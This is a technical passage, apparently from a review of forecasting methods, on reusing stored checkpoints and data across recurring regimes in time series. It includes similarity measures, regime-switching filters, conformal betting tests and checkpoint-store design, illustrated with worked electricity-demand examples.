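Old blocks usually contain observations from more than one regime. Some include short regimes that went undetected, and any delay in detecting a change leaves the first observations of the new regime at the end of the previous block. Re-estimating the date of the change later only partly corrects this. Even with the complete series and both levels known, noise leaves the date uncertain by about σ²/Δ² observations, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Δ is the difference between the levels.

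Suppose that σ = 1 and a tenth of the stored observations come from a level that is higher by 1. The average of the stored observations is then too high by 0.1, however many there are. The random error falls from about 0.1 with 100 observations to about 0.03 with 1,000, so adding more of the same data soon stops helping. After 400 steps in the current regime, the average of the new observations alone has an error of only about 0.05, so mixing in the old data would make the forecast worse.

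A block's bias enters every forecast that uses the block, so the error accumulates with repeated use, and the cap limits the total. A block of 100 observations with a bias of 0.1 can contribute at most 100 × 0.1 × 5 = 50 to the total error, however long the series runs. The factor is 5 because the last use can take the exposure slightly above 4. When the same regime returns later, it supplies new blocks to replace the retired ones. The paper constructs a series with three levels and about √T changes on which the algorithm's error, without a cap, grows roughly as T^(5/8) instead of T^(1/2).

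The paper tested the cap on series that began with 480 steps of mostly undetected short changes, followed by 64 long segments. Compared with unlimited reuse, a cap of 4 raised the total error by 13.6 when the early data were clean and lowered it by 241 when 40% of the early data came from the wrong level. A cap of 2 gave the lowest error of all the settings tested when that share was 30% or 40%. The best amount of reuse therefore depends on how pure the stored blocks are, which an operator cannot observe directly.

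### Simulated series and an electronic nose

To check the growth rates, *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* simulated series of length T, from 4,096 to 1,048,576 steps, with four levels and √T/4 segments. On a log-log plot of error against T, the slope was 0.725 without reuse, 0.540 with the algorithm and 0.490 with perfect reuse. The theory predicts 0.75 without reuse and 0.5 with perfect reuse. Making the series ten times longer multiplied the error by about 5.3 without reuse and 3.5 with the algorithm.

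The gain was smaller with noise from a real record of processor use on Amazon's cloud. The data had 24 segments at three levels. Perfect reuse with known jump dates would ideally divide the error by √(24/3) = 2.8, but the algorithm's error was only 16.9% lower than without reuse. One reason is that the first forecast after each jump misses by the full size of the jump, with or without stored data, and the jumps are very large compared with the noise.

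The test on recorded sensor data used an electronic nose, a device that identifies vapours from the combined response of many gas sensors. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, recorded 62 sensors over twelve months. One of the substances was diacetyl, in solutions of 0 (the blank), 0.1 and 1 parts per million (ppm). The reuse study trained a linear regression on the first eight days to predict concentration from the sensor responses, tuned the algorithms on the next eight days, and tested them on the remaining 21. Each test day contributed one segment per concentration, for a total of 63.

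Averaged over 500 randomised schedules, the mean absolute errors were:

| Method | Error (ppm) |
|---|---|
| ECR, with reuse | 0.091 |
| Moving average that gives recent readings more weight | 0.112 |
| Same change detector, no reuse | 0.117 |
| CONDOR, a weighted combination of stored models | 0.1185 |

Reuse lowered the error by 22% compared with the same detector without reuse. But access to old models is not enough on its own. CONDOR regularly resets all its stored models to equal weights, including those for the wrong concentrations, and its error was slightly higher than with no reuse.

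The two lower concentrations were hard to tell apart, because they differ by 0.1 ppm and the readings scattered by about the same amount. But the same three concentrations came back every day, which favoured reuse. Wörner and colleagues measured the samples in a fixed order, so the irregular returns come from reshuffling in the reuse study. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can cope with real sensor noise and drift, but not that such returns occur naturally. Estimating a constant level, as in this test, is also simpler than forecasting a day of demand.

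### A better starting point

A neural forecaster can gain from reuse in a second way. When it adapts in a limited number of gradient steps, a checkpoint may start closer to the best parameters than the live model does. Kumar and colleagues give a bound for this, assuming that only the output layer adapts and that the error surface is bowl-shaped:

expected error after K steps ≤ noise + ρ^(2K) · (1 − s)² · D²

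Here ρ is the contraction, the fraction of the distance to the best parameters that remains after each step. The similarity score s lies between 0 and 1, and D is the largest distance from which the live model might have to start. Without a checkpoint, the factor (1 − s)² is absent. The number of steps that a checkpoint saves is therefore

ΔK = −log(1 − s) / |log ρ|

With s = 0.85 and ρ = 0.95, this is 1.90/0.0513, or about 37 steps. Their method takes at most 25 steps per batch, so by this formula the live model could not catch up within one batch.

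In the one-parameter demand example, where each gradient step halved the gap (ρ = 0.5), reusing a checkpoint with a similarity of 0.85 saves fewer than three steps. At the lower learning rate, where each step closed a tenth of the gap, it saves 18. An operator should therefore tune the live model's learning rate before crediting a checkpoint with the saving.

A simulation in *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows how much a good starting point can help when regimes return exactly. In bandit problems, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the rewards. Three regimes alternated over 2,000 rounds, and each time one returned, the algorithm reloaded what it had learned in that regime. Its regret (the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option) was 59% lower than that of the best alternative. Some of this reduction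 may come from dropping unsuitable data at once, because the paper attributes the poor results of two alternatives to slow forgetting.

To derive their bound, Kumar and colleagues assume without proof that batches with similar data have similar best parameters. Their score compares the distributions of the values and a few summary statistics. If the whole daily demand curve moves two hours later, the distribution of hourly values and the correlation between neighbouring hours stay the same, so the score stays close to 1. But a network that takes the hour of the day as an input needs different parameters, and the old checkpoint would forecast the evening peak two hours too early.

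*Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019), which studies how to learn a good common starting point for many tasks, avoids this assumption by defining tasks as similar when their best parameters are close together. This definition suits the theory, but an operator cannot measure how close a new regime's best parameters are to the others before learning that regime. If the best parameters for all regimes are close together, one common starting point may serve them all without separate checkpoints.

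As a safeguard, Kumar and colleagues load a checkpoint only if its error on recent data is at least 30% below the live model's. They argue that such a checkpoint must be closer to the best parameters, which follows only if the error surface is about equally steep in every direction. At the best learning rate, a contraction of 0.95 implies that the steepest direction is 39 times as curved as the flattest. The 30% threshold then allows an accepted checkpoint to be up to √(0.7 × 39) = 5.2 times as far from the best parameters as the live model. The argument would hold on an equally steep surface, but there the live model would reach the best parameters in about one step, so the checkpoint would save almost nothing. The error test can still be useful because it measures accuracy directly.

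### The cost of choosing the wrong model

A store with several models creates another source of error, which is choosing the wrong one. *Continuous Evolution Pool* describes a method that keeps a separate forecaster for each regime and selects one by comparing simple statistics of the input. Its sketch of the total excess loss over T steps has three parts:

excess loss ≤ ε · T · L + c · √(MT) + M · W · L

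Here ε is the probability of choosing the wrong forecaster at a given step, L is the largest possible loss in one step, c is a constant, and W is the number of steps a new forecaster takes to warm up. The second term is the loss from learning M regimes, as in perfect reuse. The third term does not grow with T.

The paper drops the first term from its final result, arguing that ε is negligible when the regimes have clearly different statistics. But the regimes do not become more different as the series gets longer, and if ε stays fixed, this term grows in proportion to T. With four regimes, L = c = 1 and a wrong choice in 1% of steps, the term for wrong choices is 100 over 10,000 steps and the term for learning is 200. Over a million steps, they are 10,000 and 2,000. The claimed √T growth holds only if ε falls at least as fast as 1/√T.

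According to the same sketch, the excess loss of a single, continuously updated model grows in proportion to T. In the mean-tracking problem, this happens only if the number of changes also grows in proportion to T. The loss from detecting changes then grows at the same rate for every method that has to infer them from the data, even one with a perfect store. A pool of models could avoid this loss if the changes were known in advance, for example from the calendar, but a single model can use the same information.

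## Comparing a new batch with stored ones

To choose a checkpoint, the operator must work out which earlier regime, if any, the newest batch resembles. The operator can compare the values in the new batch with those in each stored batch. This takes little computation, but it can match two batches that call for opposite forecasts. The operator can also run every stored model on the new batch and compare the errors, which directly tests the rule linking past values to future ones.

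### Four measures of similarity

Kumar and colleagues combine four measures, each rescaled so that 1 means no difference. In the formulas below, q is the new batch, s is a stored batch, and F(x) is the share of a batch's values that are at most x.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic D is the largest gap between the two curves F:

D = max |F_q(x) − F_s(x)|, similarity = 1 − D

Suppose the stored batch contains demand of 48, 50, 52 and 54 GW, and the new one 51, 53, 55 and 57 GW. Half of the stored values but none of the new ones are at or below 50 GW, so D = 0.5. The statistic responds to any change in the distribution of values, such as a single peak splitting into two, and it does not depend on the unit of measurement. But once the two ranges no longer overlap, D is 1 however far apart they are. Lanzante (2021), in *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of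 serial correlation*, notes that D is more sensitive near the middle of the distribution, and that the Anderson–Darling test is more sensitive in the tails. If the highest 2% of hourly values rise by 10 GW, D cannot exceed 0.02, even though those hours may matter most to a grid operator.

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the whole area between the two curves:

W₁ = ∫ |F_q(x) − F_s(x)| dx, similarity = 1/(1 + W₁/R)

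R is the larger of the two batches' ranges (maximum minus minimum). For batches of equal size, W₁ is the average gap between corresponding values after sorting each batch, which is 3 GW in the example. W₁ keeps growing as the batches move apart, so it measures how far a level has shifted. R is the weak point because it depends on only two values. With W₁ = 3 GW and a range of 30 GW, the similarity is 0.91, but one faulty reading that stretches the range to 150 GW raises the similarity to 0.98.

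The third measure compares five summary statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, the skewness (asymmetry), the excess kurtosis (how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution) and the lag-1 autocorrelation (between each value and the next). If r is the vector of these five numbers and ‖r‖ is its length, then

similarity = 1/(1 + ‖r_q − r_s‖ / ½(‖r_q‖ + ‖r_s‖))

This is the only one of the four measures that depends on the order of the values, but it uses the five statistics on their raw scales. A mean of 50 GW makes up almost the whole length of the vector, while an autocorrelation always lies between −1 and 1. In megawatts the mean is 50,000, and the autocorrelation has almost no influence. An operator could avoid this by dividing each statistic by its usual variation from batch to batch.

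The variance ratio is, despite its name, a ratio of standard deviations:

similarity = min(σ_q, σ_s)/max(σ_q, σ_s)

Standard deviations of 4 and 5 GW give a ratio of 0.8. The ratio detects only changes in volatility, so it would miss a change in the mean.

### The combined score

Kumar and colleagues add the four similarities with fixed weights:

score = 0.3 · KS + 0.3 · Wasserstein + 0.2 · summary statistics + 0.2 · variance ratio

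A checkpoint becomes a candidate for loading when its score is at least 0.75. The two measures that use the full distribution have the larger weights. The paper's weights were set in advance and not tuned.

In the paper's test, each measure used alone gave a higher squared error than the combination. The error was 1.8% higher with the Wasserstein distance, 2.1% higher with the KS statistic, 5.7% higher with the variance ratio and 8.3% higher with the summary statistics. The test covered one architecture (a small recurrent network), one horizon (96 steps) and two series (a record of transformer temperatures and a synthetic series in which three regimes alternate).

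These figures are weak evidence of how well the score recognises regimes, because the score also sets the learning rate, with larger gradient steps for less familiar batches. In the main experiments, the method never loaded a checkpoint on the synthetic series and loaded one on only 2.3% of the batches of the transformer series. The differences between the measures therefore probably come almost entirely from the learning rate.

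### The same values under the opposite rule

Consider two series with mean 0 and variance 1:

- stored regime: x_t = 0.8 · x_{t−1} + e_t
- new regime: x_t = −0.8 · x_{t−1} + e_t

The noise e_t is normal with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which keeps the variance of each series at 1. The lag-1 autocorrelation is +0.8 in the stored regime, where a high value tends to be followed by another high value, and −0.8 in the new regime, where it tends to be followed by a low one. Both series have the same normal distribution, so the KS, Wasserstein and variance-ratio similarities all equal 1, apart from sampling error.

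Only the summary statistics differ. The two vectors, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0, 0, −0.8), each have length 1.28 and are 1.6 apart, so their similarity is 1/(1 + 1.6/1.28) = 0.44. The combined score is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.44 + 0.2 = 0.89, above the threshold of 0.75. The score would be 0.80 even if the summary similarity were zero, so with these weights a difference in autocorrelation can never rule out a checkpoint if the values have the same distribution.

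The stored model forecasts 0.8x when the average next value is −0.8x. Its expected squared error one step ahead is 1.6² + 0.36 = 2.92, while a model with the right coefficient would have an error of 0.36. The reloaded model's error is almost three times the error of 1 from forecasting zero every time.

Adding 100 to every value in both series leaves these errors unchanged, because the forecasts move up by 100 too. But the vectors of summary statistics now have a length of about 100, so a distance of 1.6 is small by comparison, and the combined score rises to 0.997.

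The table also includes a case with the opposite problem, in which the new series keeps the coefficient 0.8 but has a mean 1.5 standard deviations higher. The calculation assumes that a batch has a range of 6.

| New batch, compared with the stored one | KS | Wasserstein | Summary statistics | Variance ratio | Score | Squared error of stored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, same values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
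| Opposite rule, both means 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.89 | 2.92 |
| Opposite rule, both means 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.997 | 2.92 |
| Coefficient still 0.8, mean higher by 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the stored model's forecasts are too low by only 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, but the score excludes it. The score thus accepts the model with an error of 2.92 and rejects the one with an error of 0.45, because the similarity of two batches' values does not establish whether they follow the same rule for the future. The loss gate, which also checks a candidate's error on recent data, would normally stop the bad reload, but it cannot bring back a good checkpoint that the score has already excluded.

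Kumar and colleagues prove that, for continuous distributions, a score of exactly 1 means the two distributions are equal. This result applies to the distribution of individual values, not their order. For example, a batch and its reverse have the same values and the same lag-1 autocorrelation, so they score 1 if the summary statistics cover the whole batch. Suppose the stored series climbs by one unit an hour from 0 to 23 and then drops back to 0. In reverse, it jumps from 0 to 23 and then falls by one unit an hour. A stored model that predicts each value from the previous one would be wrong on the reversed series by 2 units in 22 hours of every day and by 22 units in the other two.

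Comparing sequences instead of distributions takes the order of values into account, but similar sequences may still continue differently. In *Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting*, Zhou, Schöner and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar sequences have similar continuations on two standard datasets. For each window of 720 values, they found the ten most strongly correlated windows in the training data and measured how well the next 96 values after each one matched those that followed the original window. For electricity consumption, windows that matched the original more closely also had continuations that matched more closely on average, with a rank correlation of 1.000. For exchange rates, the rank correlation was only 0.285. Both correlations were calculated from averages for each of the ten ranks, so even the perfect correlation does not mean that every similar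 past had a similar future.

The augmented Dickey–Fuller test classified 97.2% of the electricity series as stationary, but only 12.5% of the exchange-rate series. Zhou and colleagues also score earlier windows higher if they come from the same hour, weekday and month, because a window can have the right shape but come from the wrong time of day. This would help in the earlier example, where a daily demand curve moved by two hours.

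### Comparing predictions

Running the stored models on new data resolves the example with opposite coefficients almost at once. A convenient measure is the Gaussian log-likelihood, which is higher the better a model's errors fit a normal distribution with the error variance expected of that model:

log L_k = −½ Σ [log(2πσ_k²) + e²_{k,t}/σ_k²]

Here e_{k,t} is the error of model k at time t, and σ_k² is its expected error variance. If that variance is 0.36 for both models, each new observation favours the right one by (2.92 − 0.36)/(2 × 0.36) ≈ 3.6 on the log scale, or a factor of about 35. The KS statistic would not separate the regimes however long the operator waited.

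The likelihood also depends on the size of the fluctuations, so if two models make identical forecasts, it is higher for the one whose σ_k is closer to the recent noise. This matters for forecast intervals but not for point forecasts, for which squared error is the more direct criterion. With either criterion, the operator has to compare the models on the same data, because every model's error falls in a calm week and rises in a volatile one. If a checkpoint's error this month differs from its error two years ago, the reason may only be that one period was harder to forecast.

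A study of classifiers turns this idea into a definition of recurrence. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, count a regime as returned if a stored model's error on the new data exceeds that of a model built from the new data by no more than a tolerance. The difference is the recall regret:

recall regret = error of the stored model − error of a model built from the new data

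Wu and colleagues measure recall regret in classification error. With squared error instead, the recall regret in the example above is 2.92 − 0.36 = 2.56. For the series with the higher mean, it is only 0.09. Unlike a distance between distributions, recall regret counts only changes that make the stored model's predictions worse. A model's error would be too low on the data used to build it, so Wu and colleagues split the new data in two and test each half with a model built from the other half. Their tolerance is 2 percentage points of classification error.

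Wu and colleagues use a simpler rule to choose among stored models during operation. Each model k receives a weight proportional to exp(−10 · ℓ_k), where ℓ_k is its average loss on the latest batch with known outcomes. If the best model has a loss of 0.2 and another has 0.7, the second gets less than 1% of the weight of the first. The rule leaves out older batches because they may belong to the previous regime. The weights are therefore always one batch late, and they fluctuate with the noise in a single batch when the models are about equally good. To limit the resulting errors, Wu and colleagues mix the result with the prediction of a model that uses only recent data, in proportions that depend on the losses of about the last ten batches.

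An earlier method compares the models' predictions. *Recurring concept meta-learning for evolving data streams* (Anderson, Koh and colleagues, 2019) trains a new classifier after each detected change and looks for the stored classifier whose labels for the new data best match the new one's. It keeps training both and, at the next change, retains the more accurate one. A new forecaster would need some data before its forecasts were a useful reference, so this approach doesn't avoid the delay.

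### Hidden regimes and their probabilities

The methods so far pick or weight a model after each batch. A Markov-switching model, which the economist James Hamilton introduced in 1989, instead keeps a running probability for each regime. Bessec and Bouabdallah (2005), in *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*, describe a simple version:

y_t = ν(s_t) + φ · y_{t−1} + u_t

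The regime s_t is hidden and determines the intercept ν, φ is the same in both regimes, and u_t is noise. A transition matrix gives the probability p_ij of moving from regime i to regime j in one step. After each observation, the filter updates the probability of each regime in two steps. It first applies the transition probabilities to yesterday's result, then multiplies by the likelihood of today's observation:

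P(s_t = j | data up to t) ∝ L_j(y_t) · Σ_i p_ij · P(s_{t−1} = i | data up to t − 1)

In the demand example, suppose the ratio of evening to noon demand averages 1.10 in regime A and 1.00 in regime B, with a daily standard deviation of 0.02 and a 5% chance of switching each day. Yesterday, regime A had a probability of 2%. The chance of a switch raises this to 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8% before today's data arrive. Today's ratio is 1.06, two standard deviations from A's average and three from B's. A ratio of 1.06 is 12 times as likely under A as under B, so the probability of A rises to 47%. If tomorrow's ratio is 1.07, the probability reaches 99%. A single ambiguous day does not trigger a full switch, and the operator can average the two models' forecasts in the meantime.

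Such models have a poor forecasting record. Dacco and Satchell (1999), in *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?*, showed that when a series' trend switches between regimes, even the true model can have a higher squared error than a random walk, because a small rate of error in predicting the coming regime cancels the benefit of knowing the model. In the demand example, choosing the wrong ratio for a day adds 25 GW² to that day's squared error. If a continuously updated live model is off by 1 GW, it adds 1 GW² every day. Switching between two perfect models is then better only if the choice is wrong on fewer than 4% of days.

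Bessec and Bouabdallah examined a wider range of models by simulation. They generated data from two-regime switching models, then compared forecasts from a fitted Markov-switching model with those from an ordinary linear one. Even on this data, the switching model's errors were at most 12% smaller, and the advantage disappeared at long horizons. Failure to predict future regimes accounted for about 60% of the total error on average, while uncertainty about past and current regimes contributed almost nothing.

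In those simulations, one regime lasted 20 periods on average and the other between 3 and 7, while the forecasts reached up to eight periods ahead, so the regime often changed before the forecast ended. An operator who forecasts one day ahead in regimes that last two months has a much easier task, because the chance of a change on any given day is below 2%. In *Regime Switches in Interest Rates* (Ang and Bekaert, 2002), regime-switching models did forecast American, German and British interest rates better than single-regime models, and adding international interest-rate data improved the forecasts.

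### A betting test for reuse

A conformal martingale tests whether new data could have come from the same source as a reference set. It requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. The test has three steps:

1. **Score each new observation.** The score measures how unusual the observation is, for example by the size of the stored model's error.
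2. **Turn the score into a p-value.** This is roughly the share of reference observations that are at least as unusual. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. **Bet against an even spread.** The test starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each observation by a factor that depends on the p-value. The factors average 1 if the spread is even, so the capital grows systematically only if it is not.

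*ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift* (2024) states that a capital of 100 is enough to reject exchangeability at the 1% level. A simple bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 when the p-value is below one half and by 0.5 otherwise. In the example with opposite coefficients, the stored model's errors are so large that about 81% of the p-values fall below one half, so the capital would typically reach 100 after about 23 observations.

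*A Conformal Martingales Approach for Recurrent Concept Drift* (Eliades and Papadopoulos, 2025) uses such a test to decide whether to reuse a classifier. After detecting a change, the method compares recent data with the data that came immediately after each stored model's training set. A model qualifies if the test does not reject exchangeability and if its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, exceeds a threshold based on its past performance. The method trains a new model only if no stored one qualifies. On three classification streams, this avoided up to 94% of retrainings, and accuracy was less than 3 percentage points lower than with retraining every time. Reuse therefore saved computation and data but did not improve predictions.

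This method needs some changes for forecasting. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) guarantees the test's validity only for exchangeable observations, and hourly demand is not exchangeable even within one regime, since 3 a.m. always follows 2 a.m. Applying the test to forecast errors is more reasonable, because a model that has captured the rule leaves errors with little structure. The errors of overlapping 24-hour forecasts are still correlated, though, so it is safer to test one summary of the errors per day. When the recent window is short, failing to reject a stored model is weak evidence that its regime has returned. With five observations, the simple bet can reach a capital of at most 1.5⁵ = 7.6, which is too low to reject any stored model.

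### Learned representations of regimes

Some recent systems learn to distinguish regimes instead of relying on chosen statistics. In *Fuzzy-MoE* (2026), a network called a router first identifies the regime of the input window, then combines several expert forecasters:

Ŷ = Σ_k w_k · E_k(X)

E_k(X) is the forecast of expert k, and w_k is its weight. If training adjusts the router to reduce forecast error, this favours separating series that have the same values but follow opposite rules. But the router can only weight the experts it has, so it also assigns weights to an unprecedented regime, and those weights alone may not show that no expert fits.

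*DeRegiME* (2026) learns a mixture of regimes for probabilistic forecasts and focuses on recurring states of uncertainty, so two of its regimes may differ mainly in the size of the fluctuations. The paper also warns that the regime numbers are arbitrary. Regime 2 in one training run may be regime 5 in the next. An operator who retrains the network that assigns the labels therefore has to relabel all stored batches, which requires keeping the raw data.

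The operator can also compare embeddings, the vectors a large pretrained model uses to represent a window of data. *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) studies which kinds of change these vectors preserve and which they suppress. One model it examines, MOMENT, learns by reconstructing hidden segments. This preserves prominent temporal patterns but makes the embedding less sensitive to variation irrelevant to reconstruction, which may still matter for a forecast. Before relying on an embedding, the operator can test it on constructed pairs, such as the series with opposite coefficients or a batch and its reverse.

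### Thresholds for dependent data

Every comparison needs a threshold for how large a difference chance can produce, and standard thresholds assume independent observations. For two batches of n₁ and n₂ values, the usual KS test reports a difference at the 5% level if

D > 1.36 · √((n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂))

With 750 values in each batch, the limit is 0.07. But neighbouring hours of demand are similar, so 750 of them carry much less information than 750 independent values. If each value depends on the past only through the one before it, a common approximation for the effective number of observations is

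n_eff = n · (1 − r)/(1 + r)

where r is the lag-1 autocorrelation. With r = 0.8, the 750 values count as 83, and the limit rises to 0.21. A difference of 0.15 between two batches would then be quite ordinary, but the standard test would report it as highly significant, and the operator would reject a regime that had in fact returned.

Lanzante measured the size of this problem on simulated daily data. At autocorrelations that may be common in records such as daily temperature, 30 to 50% of the standard test's results were false positives. Using the effective sample size instead missed about 5 to 10% of significant differences. Lanzante therefore recommends critical values from simulations and provides tables of them. With negative autocorrelation, the formula gives an n_eff larger than n, so the standard limit is too lax and real differences can be mistaken for chance. By default, Lanzante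 caps n_eff at n.

The approximation does not suit hourly demand very well, because demand also depends on the same hour of the previous day and week. A block bootstrap needs no such model of the dependence. It creates artificial series by drawing blocks of consecutive values from the data, which preserves the dependence within each block. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (Chandy, Schifano and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for testing whether one series follows a given type of distribution, and an operator could adapt the resampling to compare two batches. The paper's standard block length is the cube root of the number of values, or about ten for a batch of 750. Ten hours is less than half a day, so blocks of whole days or weeks would suit hourly demand better.

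Fixed thresholds such as 0.75 have the same weakness, because the spread of scores between two batches from the same regime varies with the batches' length and the dependence between observations. As with the matching threshold for historical segments, the operator can set these thresholds using batches that share a regime. Likelihoods and regime probabilities also need to be corrected for dependence, because multiplying the likelihoods of 24 correlated hourly errors as if they were independent produces far too much certainty.

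### Batch length, delay and noise

A longer batch gives a more reliable comparison but delays the decision. Suppose that a regime returns, that the right checkpoint has daily errors with standard deviation σ, and that the live model makes the same errors plus a constant bias b. The daily difference between their squared errors has a mean of b² and a standard deviation of 2bσ. For the average over n days to be two standard deviations above zero, the operator needs

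n = 16σ²/b²

With σ = 1 GW, a bias of 4 GW takes one day to detect, 2 GW takes four days, 1 GW takes 16 days and 0.5 GW takes 64. The regime is therefore recognised fastest when reusing the checkpoint would reduce error most. The squared error accumulated over the n days before detection is n · b² = 16σ² in every case, because a smaller bias adds less error per day but takes longer to detect. If the regime returns for only a month, the operator cannot detect a bias below about 0.7 GW in time to use the checkpoint. Detection is harder still if the live model keeps adapting, because its bias shrinks while the evidence accumulates.

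Kumar and colleagues compute the summary statistics from only the last three seasonal cycles, which is 72 hours for hourly data with a daily cycle. This short window makes the statistics more current but less reliable. Tuesday to Thursday has a different mean from three days that include a weekend, even within the same regime. With an autocorrelation of 0.8, the 72 values are equivalent to only eight independent ones. Using full weeks would remove the weekday effect but lengthen the delay.

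Longer batches are also more likely to contain a change of regime. Wu and colleagues tested the effect on eight synthetic streams cut into segments of 500 observations. When the cuts coincided with the changes, using stored data improved accuracy by 3.1 percentage points over starting afresh after each detected change. When the changes fell 200 observations into the segments, the stored data mixed two regimes, and accuracy was 3.7 points lower than without stored data. Realigning the cuts with the changes in the same streams restored a gain of 3.0 points.

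## Storing, choosing and loading checkpoints

A checkpoint store needs rules for what to save, when to save it, which checkpoint to choose, how to use it and what to delete. Published systems differ on every point, and a poor rule at one stage can undo the benefit of good ones elsewhere. For example, a system that deletes everything older than five months cannot reuse last winter's model this winter, however well it compares batches.

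### What to save

RG-TTA, the method of Kumar and colleagues, saves each checkpoint together with the raw values of its batch, the five summary statistics and the data-scaling settings. It needs the raw values to compare the stored batch's distribution with that of a later batch.

As described earlier, a network's old parameters work only with the scaling settings from the same time. Without those settings, even a perfect checkpoint can appear inaccurate. Suppose a network learned that evening demand is 1.10 times noon demand while the scaling used a mean of 50 GW and a standard deviation of 5 GW. On that scale, the rule is

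output = 1.1 × input + 1

With the checkpoint's original scaling, a mean of 50 GW and a standard deviation of 5 GW, a noon demand of 60 GW becomes an input of +2. The output is 3.2, which gives the correct forecast of 50 + 5 × 3.2 = 66 GW. If the operator loads the same parameters but keeps the current scaling, with a mean of 60 GW and a standard deviation of 10 GW, the input is 0, the output is 1, and the forecast is 60 + 10 × 1 = 70 GW. Every forecast is 4 GW too high, so an operator who tests the checkpoint on recent error would probably reject it even though its parameters are exactly right.

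SimReuse, the tool in *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps*, avoids the mismatch by scaling each whole series to the range 0 to 1 before cutting it into segments. This works on historical data, but an operator doesn't know the future minimum and maximum. Networks that rescale every input window by its own mean and standard deviation also avoid most of the mismatch.

Disk space is rarely an obstacle. The small recurrent network that Kumar and colleagues tested has about 71,000 parameters, which take up roughly 0.3 MB at four bytes each, so a thousand copies need about 0.3 GB. RG-TTA changes only the output layer during deployment, about 10,000 parameters in this network, so its checkpoints share all their other parameters and the operator could save the output layer alone. But this means that reloading a checkpoint restores only an earlier output layer. In the paper's experiments,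 the lower layers learned from only 720 observations, or 30 days of hourly data. If they missed a pattern that appears only in another season, no checkpoint contains it.

### When to add an entry

RG-TTA adds a checkpoint after every batch. CONDOR, a classification method from *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse* (Zhao, Cai and Zhou, 2018), trains a new model when it detects a change, or otherwise after a fixed number of observations, usually 50. The *Continuous Evolution Pool* adds a forecaster only when the level of the series has moved far enough.

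Separate models fit their own regimes better, but each learns from less data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting*, calculated this trade-off for linear models. With K regimes, d parameters per model and noise of variance σ², the expected squared error in excess of the minimum, added up over all observations, is

- for one shared model: B + σ²d
- for K separate models: Kσ²d

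B is the error that arises because one set of parameters cannot fit every regime. Splitting pays only if B exceeds (K − 1)σ²d.

If two equally long regimes have evening-to-noon demand ratios of 1.10 and 1.00, a shared model with a ratio of 1.05 is off by 2.5 GW when noon demand is 50 GW. This adds 6.25 GW² to the squared error per observation. With σ² = 1 GW² and a single parameter, separate models do better than the shared model after the first observation. If each model has to learn an output layer of 10,000 parameters from scratch, separate models do better only after about 10,000/6.25 = 1,600 observations. A new entry should therefore start as a copy of an existing model, which leaves less to learn.

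### One forecaster per regime

The *Continuous Evolution Pool* stores no past observations, for cases where privacy rules forbid keeping them. Each forecaster has an address made up of a mean and a standard deviation. The pool starts with one forecaster, trained on the first quarter of the series, and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the input window.
2. Find the forecaster with the nearest address, by straight-line distance.
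3. If the window's mean is more than three of that address's standard deviations away, copy the forecaster and give the copy the window's mean and standard deviation as its address. A new forecaster must process 15 windows before the pool can copy it in this way.
4. Forecast with the nearest forecaster, or with the new copy if there is one.
5. When the true values arrive, update only the forecaster that made the forecast, along with its address. Skip the update if the mean of the true values is itself more than three standard deviations from the address, because the series may already have entered another regime.
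6. Delete any forecaster that has been idle for too long.

The choice depends only on the input window, so the pool can switch before the true values arrive. But a window that spans a change still contains old data. If demand rises by 10 GW, the mean of a 60-hour window rises by only 4 GW in the first 24 hours.

Updating only one forecaster at a time leaves the others unchanged. Many systems with several forecasters instead blend their outputs and update each one in proportion to its weight. Suppose the winter forecaster keeps a weight of 5% during the summer. In the earlier one-parameter example, each full gradient step closed half the gap to the current ratio, so a step at 5% strength closes 2.5% of it. After 90 such steps, the winter forecaster's ratio has moved about 90% of the way to the summer ratio. In the paper's comparison, choosing the nearest forecaster gave a lower error than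 two kinds of blending on five of eight series. Blending did better on the other three, where the pool rarely added forecasters.

The three-standard-deviation rule is less sensitive than it sounds. An address gives a weight of 0.8 to a short-term part and 0.2 to a long-term part. According to the paper's formulas, the short-term standard deviation is the typical spread of values within a window, while the long-term standard deviation is the spread of the window means. If hourly demand varies by 5 GW within a window, mostly because of the daily cycle, and the window means vary by 2 GW, the combined value is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 GW. Average demand must then move by more than 13 GW before the pool adds a forecaster. The pool would not add one after a factory closure that lowered average demand by 8 GW, which is four times the usual variation of the window means.

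The straight-line distance can also pick the wrong forecaster. Suppose regime A has a mean of 50 GW and a standard deviation of 1 GW, regime B has 58 GW and 4 GW, and a new window has 53 GW and 2 GW. The window is 3.2 from A and 5.4 from B, so the pool chooses A. But for normally distributed values, the paper gives a measure of misfit per observation, apart from a constant:

log σ + (s² + (m − μ)²)/(2σ²)

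Here m and s are the window's mean and standard deviation, and μ and σ are the regime's. The misfit is 6.5 for A and 2.3 for B, because a deviation of 3 GW is extreme in A and ordinary in B. The paper acknowledges that the two criteria differ and presents the distance as a shortcut that takes little computation.

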